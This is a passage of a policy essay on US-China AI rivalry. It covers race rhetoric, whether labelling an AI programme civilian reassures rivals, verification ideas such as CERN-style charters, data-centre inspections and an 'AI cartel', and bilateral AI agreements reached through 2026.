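Genesis is a limited test of Chinese reactions, because it does not openly seek a decisive advantage over other countries. A state project to build AGI first would be more alarming. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that advocates of such a project wrongly assume rivals would accept being left behind. The three expect rivals to sabotage it, first through espionage and cyberattacks and then, if those fail, by attacking data centres. They think this threat already deters any state from trying to dominate through AI, much as fear of retaliation deters nuclear attack.

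Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence is decisive enough to be worth racing for, the other side would do almost anything to avoid losing, which creates a risk of war. They also expect a race to raise the risk of people losing control of the technology and of damage to liberal democracy at home. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the Stag Hunt.

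In both arguments, the main provocation is the attempt to get a decisive lead, and putting a science ministry in charge would not remove it. Calling the effort a Manhattan Project could still matter, because a rival would take the name as a sign that the government is seeking such a lead. The name would matter less if Beijing already assumed this.

The usual reply is that China competes anyway, so American restraint would only put the United States at a disadvantage. China's 2017 national AI plan supports this view, since it included defence and came seven years before the commission proposed an AGI project. Qi Haotian, of Peking University, also writes in the Tsinghua collection that neither country will show weakness in military AI and that each treats the other's new deployments as pressure to catch up.

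Qi goes further and denies that this is a security dilemma. In a security dilemma, both sides would be content with the existing balance and arm only out of fear. Qi thinks the United States and China each want to use AI to change the balance in their own favour, which could make the outcome worse. If Qi is right, reassurance would be less effective, because a civilian label can calm a government that fears attack but gives an ambitious one no reason to stop. Qi still sees room for agreements on shared dangers, such as a channel for checking whether a strange event involving AI is an accident.

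The reply is weaker for AGI than for AI in general. Lu describes a China that is investing in applications and infrastructure, and both CNAS and Rendall and colleagues found little sign of a Chinese rush to superintelligence. An American crash programme could therefore prompt a rush that is not yet happening. The size of this risk depends on what China would do otherwise. If there were an 80 per cent chance that China would start its own crash programme anyway, an American one could raise that chance by at most 20 percentage points, compared with up to 80 points if the chance were 20 per cent.

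The history in the 140-article study partly supports both sides. Chinese writers reacted to American programmes, and Beijing's 2017 plan followed two White House reports on AI so closely that some analysts called it a copy. But AlphaGo seems to have alarmed Chinese writers at least as much as any government plan did. Even if the American government avoided a state AGI project, American companies' products could still provoke the same reaction.

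### The language of a race

Trump used the word "race" in the second sentence of the Genesis order. According to the White House, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said at the July announcement that American science would help the country "win the global race for AI". Such language is part of the framing even when the work concerns water supplies and minerals, as Burgum's part of the programme did.

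Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguished three dangers in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes cooperation harder and encourages people to neglect safety. A real race would increase those pressures. The third danger is that somebody could win and gain too much power over everyone else. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh recommended presenting AI as a shared effort for the common good. Their paper argues that race talk could do harm but does not measure its effect on any government.

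CSET's *Mainframes* (2020) analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from a seven-year period to measure how often they described AI as a competition. The number that did so grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell because writing on other aspects of AI grew faster. Someone who read only the articles about competition could easily think that the whole debate had become more warlike. Because the study covered only English-language articles, it cannot show how Chinese officials responded.

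Chinese experts complain about the language of American AI policy. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that published the collection, writes that talk of winning the AI race now dominates it. Xiao thinks treating every advance as a gain for one side and a loss for the other makes cooperation on safety politically impossible when the two countries need it most. As AI systems become harder to understand, governments may also mistake a technical failure for an attack, and Xiao expects distrust to make that mistake more likely.

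Chinese writers use martial terms too. Li rejected the Manhattan comparison in the same article that called the AI competition a "protracted war". *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* finds a difference in emphasis, with Americans afraid of losing a lead and Chinese writers afraid of never closing the gap. Both fears can be used to argue for more spending, so race talk in one country can help people in the other who want larger budgets.

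### The missing experiment

All of this evidence comes from programmes that differ in more than their labels. AlphaGo and the Third Offset Strategy also differed in substance, and no military programme has the same machines and staff as Genesis. A survey experiment would isolate the effect of the label directly. Researchers would describe the same foreign data centre to all respondents, telling a random half that the science ministry runs it and the other half that the defence ministry does. They would then ask how threatening the data centre is and what the respondents' own government should do.

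No published experiment appears to have done this for a foreign AI programme. It would not be difficult, but it would need many participants if labels have effects as small as in the earlier worked example. If a civilian label raised the share of people who would call the programme peaceful from 50 to 53 per cent, researchers would need about 4,350 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the label raised the share to 60 per cent, they would need about 390 in each group.

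Even if the effect on the public were large, officials might not react the same way, because they have intelligence reports and more time to think. Researchers could recruit retired officers and policy advisers, but rarely in the thousands. Researchers could also vary both the label and the evidence, for example by telling some participants that foreign inspectors had visited the data centre. That would test whether a label still matters when people have better evidence.

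## Making a civilian AI programme believable

A government that wants rivals to believe its AI programme is civilian can take steps that are harder to fake than a label. It could ban military work in the programme's charter, choose an agency with no defence customers to run it, publish budgets and results, hire foreign staff or admit inspectors. Each step is evidence of civilian intent only to the extent that it would be a greater burden for a government with military plans than for a peaceful one.

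### A charter that bars military work

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the obvious model for a civilian AI programme. Its 1953 founding convention says it "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. No member state can change this alone, because every member must accept any amendment.

A country could set up a national AI laboratory under a similar law, but its parliament could repeal the law in a crisis, just when a rival would be most worried. A treaty with several partners would be more durable. Under it, a peaceful state would give up defence funding and the option of using the laboratory in a future war, while a hostile state would have to build a second laboratory for its weapons work or break the treaty in front of its partners.

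CERN's rule against military work restricts what the laboratory does, not what others do with its results. Armed forces around the world use the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented at CERN in 1989. An AI laboratory that published its models would likewise supply any army that could download them, including its own country's. A charter for AI would therefore have to restrict who may use the models, which would conflict with CERN's other rule, that results be made public.

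### The agency, the budget and the staff

Civilian agencies often have defence customers, as NASA did for the Shuttle. The US government could make Genesis look more civilian by moving its three weapons challenges to a separate programme with its own computers, but it would have to pay for duplicate equipment and might lose support in Congress. A hostile government that did the same would face the same costs and lose easy access to civilian researchers. But it could get around the separation by having a contractor buy the civilian agency's models for the armed forces.

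A peaceful government can easily publish its budget, but a hostile one can publish a misleading budget without much difficulty by falsifying its accounts or paying for military work through another ministry. A laboratory can also help the armed forces without payment by lending them computing time. A list of computing hours by project would be more informative, although a rival would have to trust the project descriptions.

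A peaceful laboratory that publishes its research results gives away part of its lead, while a hostile one also loses the chance to surprise an enemy. The hostile laboratory could avoid most of this loss by publishing its general models and keeping secret the versions it fine-tuned on military data.

Foreign staff can notice things that never appear in a budget. They increase the risk of espionage for any state, but a hostile state also has to hide its military work from them, probably at another site. They may reassure a rival even if none of them comes from that country. The political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that a multinational AI project without China could still reassure Beijing if America's allies seemed likely to restrain Washington. He makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection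 commissioned by the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

### An inspector visits a data centre

Suppose a government declares a civilian data centre with 100,000 AI chips and invites a foreign inspector. Each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. These numbers are illustrative.

The inspector can count the chips, compare some serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records and read the electricity meter. At full load, the declared chips should draw 140 megawatts. A reading of 210 megawatts would suggest that the site had about 50,000 undeclared chips. But if her estimate of the power per chip could be wrong by 5 per cent, she might miss about 5,000 chips.

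The number of chips also limits the size of a training run. If all the chips work at 40 per cent of their maximum speed for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The inspector can therefore rule out a run ten times as large in that period. Detailed power records may help her tell training from ordinary use, because training makes thousands of chips work in step. But operators can smooth out the resulting pattern in power use, and some training methods have a model practise tasks, which looks much like ordinary use.

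An inspector at a data centre cannot learn what anyone will do with the finished model. Suppose 1,000 military planners each use it to process a million tokens, or word fragments, a day. If the model uses 200 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for each token, it needs roughly 400 billion operations per token. Even at a tenth of their maximum speed, about 46 chips, less than 0.05 per cent of those in the data centre, could do all this work.

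Those 46 chips could also be somewhere else. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized drive. A nuclear inspector can notice that plutonium is missing from a store, but an inspector couldn't detect a copied model this way, because copying leaves the original in place.

More access would tell the inspector more, but would also expose more secrets:

| What the inspector sees | What she could learn | What the host might lose |
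|---|---|---|
| Chips and electricity meters | The number of chips and the largest possible training run | Secrecy about how much computing power it has |
| Records of chip activity | The probable size and timing of training runs | Secrecy about the pace of its research |
| Training data and code | A military purpose, if the data include, say, labelled images of missile launchers | Its companies' methods |
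| Users' questions and the model's answers | What people use the model for at this site, but not elsewhere | Patients' privacy, trade secrets or military plans |

The first two rows could support an agreement on the size of training runs, such as the one Daley considers, but they would do little to show that a programme was civilian.

### Lessons from a missile treaty

Hickey looked for a model in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Inspectors counted the missiles, checked their serial numbers and watched crews destroy them. The treaty banned a whole class of weapon, so finding one hidden missile would have proved a violation. AI has no obvious equivalent. In 2024, Hickey thought data-centre inspections needed more development before anyone could judge whether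 they were feasible, and made four other proposals.

One way to make a civilian AI programme believable is to set red lines, for example against models that can copy themselves. States would first have to agree on which risks they share, and Hickey saw no such agreement between the United States and China.

Another option is to share information through a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies". The original Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. Under the digital version, countries would test each other's models, perhaps starting among allies. This would be easy for public models, which anyone can already test. But a state might hide its results if they showed that a model could find mobile nuclear launchers. The tests would also show only what a model can do, not how its owner uses it, which is risky in a close race.

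Hickey puts most hope in "national technical means", the satellites and sensors with which states check treaties from a distance. AI models could make deception harder by combining their data, because a cheating state would have to fake images, heat and radio signals consistently. But software that is good at finding hidden missiles to verify a treaty would also be good at finding them for an attack, and Chinese military researchers already fear this.

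The last proposal is to limit the weapons that states combine with AI. An inspector can count missiles or drones, but would struggle to confirm which AI model each one runs, since the owner can change the software after the visit. A limit on the number of weapons would therefore be easier to check than a ban on using certain models in them.

### The "AI cartel"

Vaynman and Volpe had earlier placed AI in the dead zone for arms control. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA because its inspectors would see too many other secrets. Instead, they want to make weapons that use AI easier to recognise.

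Technology alone will probably make military systems harder to tell apart from civilian ones. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so it can look like a cargo ship. But governments can choose to make military systems distinctive, as the superpowers did with missile silos.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to set such standards. The standards might require military AI, but not civilian AI, to carry a digital watermark, run on special chips, stay on isolated networks and give reasons a person could follow. Members would audit each other's military systems and sell military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules, much as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group require safeguards from their customers.

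States might join because weapons that rivals can see deter them better and recognisable weapons are easier to limit later. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to important markets. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States could impose the rules alone, or even with China, because too many other states and companies matter.

This plan is weak because a watermark identifies only the military systems of governments that obey the rules. An unmarked model could be civilian, or it could be the military system of a government that breaks them. Auditors might find an unmarked model in a missile they had taken apart, but would have little chance of finding one on a planning officer's computer. The Pentagon is also moving in the opposite direction with its 30-day target for adopting commercial models.

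Vaynman and Volpe leave the detailed rules to later research but set conditions for the cartel to work. The first country to reach AGI must not gain a massive advantage from it, cheating must not bring a large or lasting military benefit, and the rules must not expose important company secrets. Officials who expect superintelligence to decide the balance of power would deny that the first condition holds.

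### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts on AI and security in October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to the English edition of the Tsinghua collection, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The participants' publications include three reports on terminology. This work is modest but useful because two governments cannot limit "military AI" if they mean different things by it.

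The US and Chinese governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing to start a new government dialogue on AI. The two countries' trade negotiators then discussed AI shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports.

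During that visit, from 23 to 25 September, the two sides set up the dialogue and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). The next round of the dialogue is due in November. The Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue", while the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)), so its use in the Energy Department's October grants is weaker evidence of American ambitions than a Chinese reader might think.

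On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve America's lead (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how this would work. Shortly before the meeting, public statements also still did not specify who would staff the incident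 channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

By early December 2026, the two governments had publicly agreed to talk, to warn each other of incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions, but they had not announced any way to check whether an AI programme was civilian. The channel could still prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Exchanging test methods would be a small step towards Hickey's digital Open Skies.

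Chinese participants in the unofficial talks do not expect much more soon. In the Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao writes that transparency about nuclear and other strategic weapons will be difficult in the near term, and suggests that Britain, France and Russia adopt the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao prefers small steps, such as joint exercises in which a system failure looks like an attack, to a grand bargain. Argentina and Brazil also started with contacts between experts, but they reached a political settlement before inspections began.

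### When openness makes a rival stronger

Openness can give a rival useful technology as well as reassurance. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller warns that sharing technology and developing it transparently may make a rival less hostile but also tend to improve its ability to attack. The danger is greatest when a laboratory releases a complete model because, as Hickey notes, users can then remove its safety measures and adapt it for military work. A government could reveal chip numbers, budgets and test results while keeping the model itself secret. This would give rivals less useful technology, but also less evidence of the programme's purpose.

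A more basic objection is that an honest civilian label may not matter. Hickey points out that a model deployed with civilian intentions could still threaten states with little access to it, if it sped up engineering that also benefited the armed forces. The owner could let the rival's hospitals and laboratories use the model over the internet without handing over a copy. Mueller thinks such inducements work best when the benefits continue only as long as both sides behave well. Such access might calm a government that feared falling behind economically, as Americans did in the 1980s, but a government that feared attack would gain little from a service its rival could switch off.

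Mueller therefore also advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival feels insecure. Officials can follow this advice without revealing secrets, but they influence the debate less than companies, which have strong reasons to promise investors dramatic results. He adds that reputations change slowly. Even if Washington exercised restraint, Beijing might remain almost as suspicious.

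A much more drastic measure would be to leave data centres open to attack, so that a rival could punish any misuse of AI. A hostile state would give up a great deal by doing this, but so would a peaceful one. Mueller notes that it would also be hard to arrange in the United States, where many private companies own the infrastructure.

### Declaring military work and limiting it

A government could declare which of its AI work is military, move that work to separate sites and accept limits on it. This would reassure rivals somewhat less at first, but they would find it easier to believe that the rest of the programme is civilian. Inspectors could also visit the civilian sites with less risk of seeing military secrets.

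In the earlier Richardson example, arms settled at 4 units when each side counted half of the other's civilian AI as military. If both truthfully declare that a quarter of it is military, and each believes the other, arms fall to 3. But if each treats the declared quarter as a minimum and still suspects half of the rest, both will count 62.5 per cent as military, and arms will rise from 4 to 4.5. A declaration without checks could therefore lead both sides to arm more.

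If a peaceful government declared its military work, foreign politicians could also quote the declaration, and an enemy would learn which sites to attack in a war. A hostile government could declare a small military programme to make a larger hidden one look civilian. To prevent this, inspectors would have to check undeclared sites too, where they would face the same problems as the inspector in the data centre.

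The limits a state accepts on military AI matter as much as its declaration that the programme is civilian. Promises about use, such as keeping humans involved in military decisions, are easy to make but hard to check before someone breaks them. A cap on the number of autonomous drones or missiles is easier to verify, although it would not cover software for planning or intelligence.

The United States and China would probably be more believable if they openly declared military AI programmes with limits than if they claimed their AI was civilian, because both countries' armed forces already use commercial AI. A charter like CERN's would better suit a new international laboratory, especially one that had never taken defence money.
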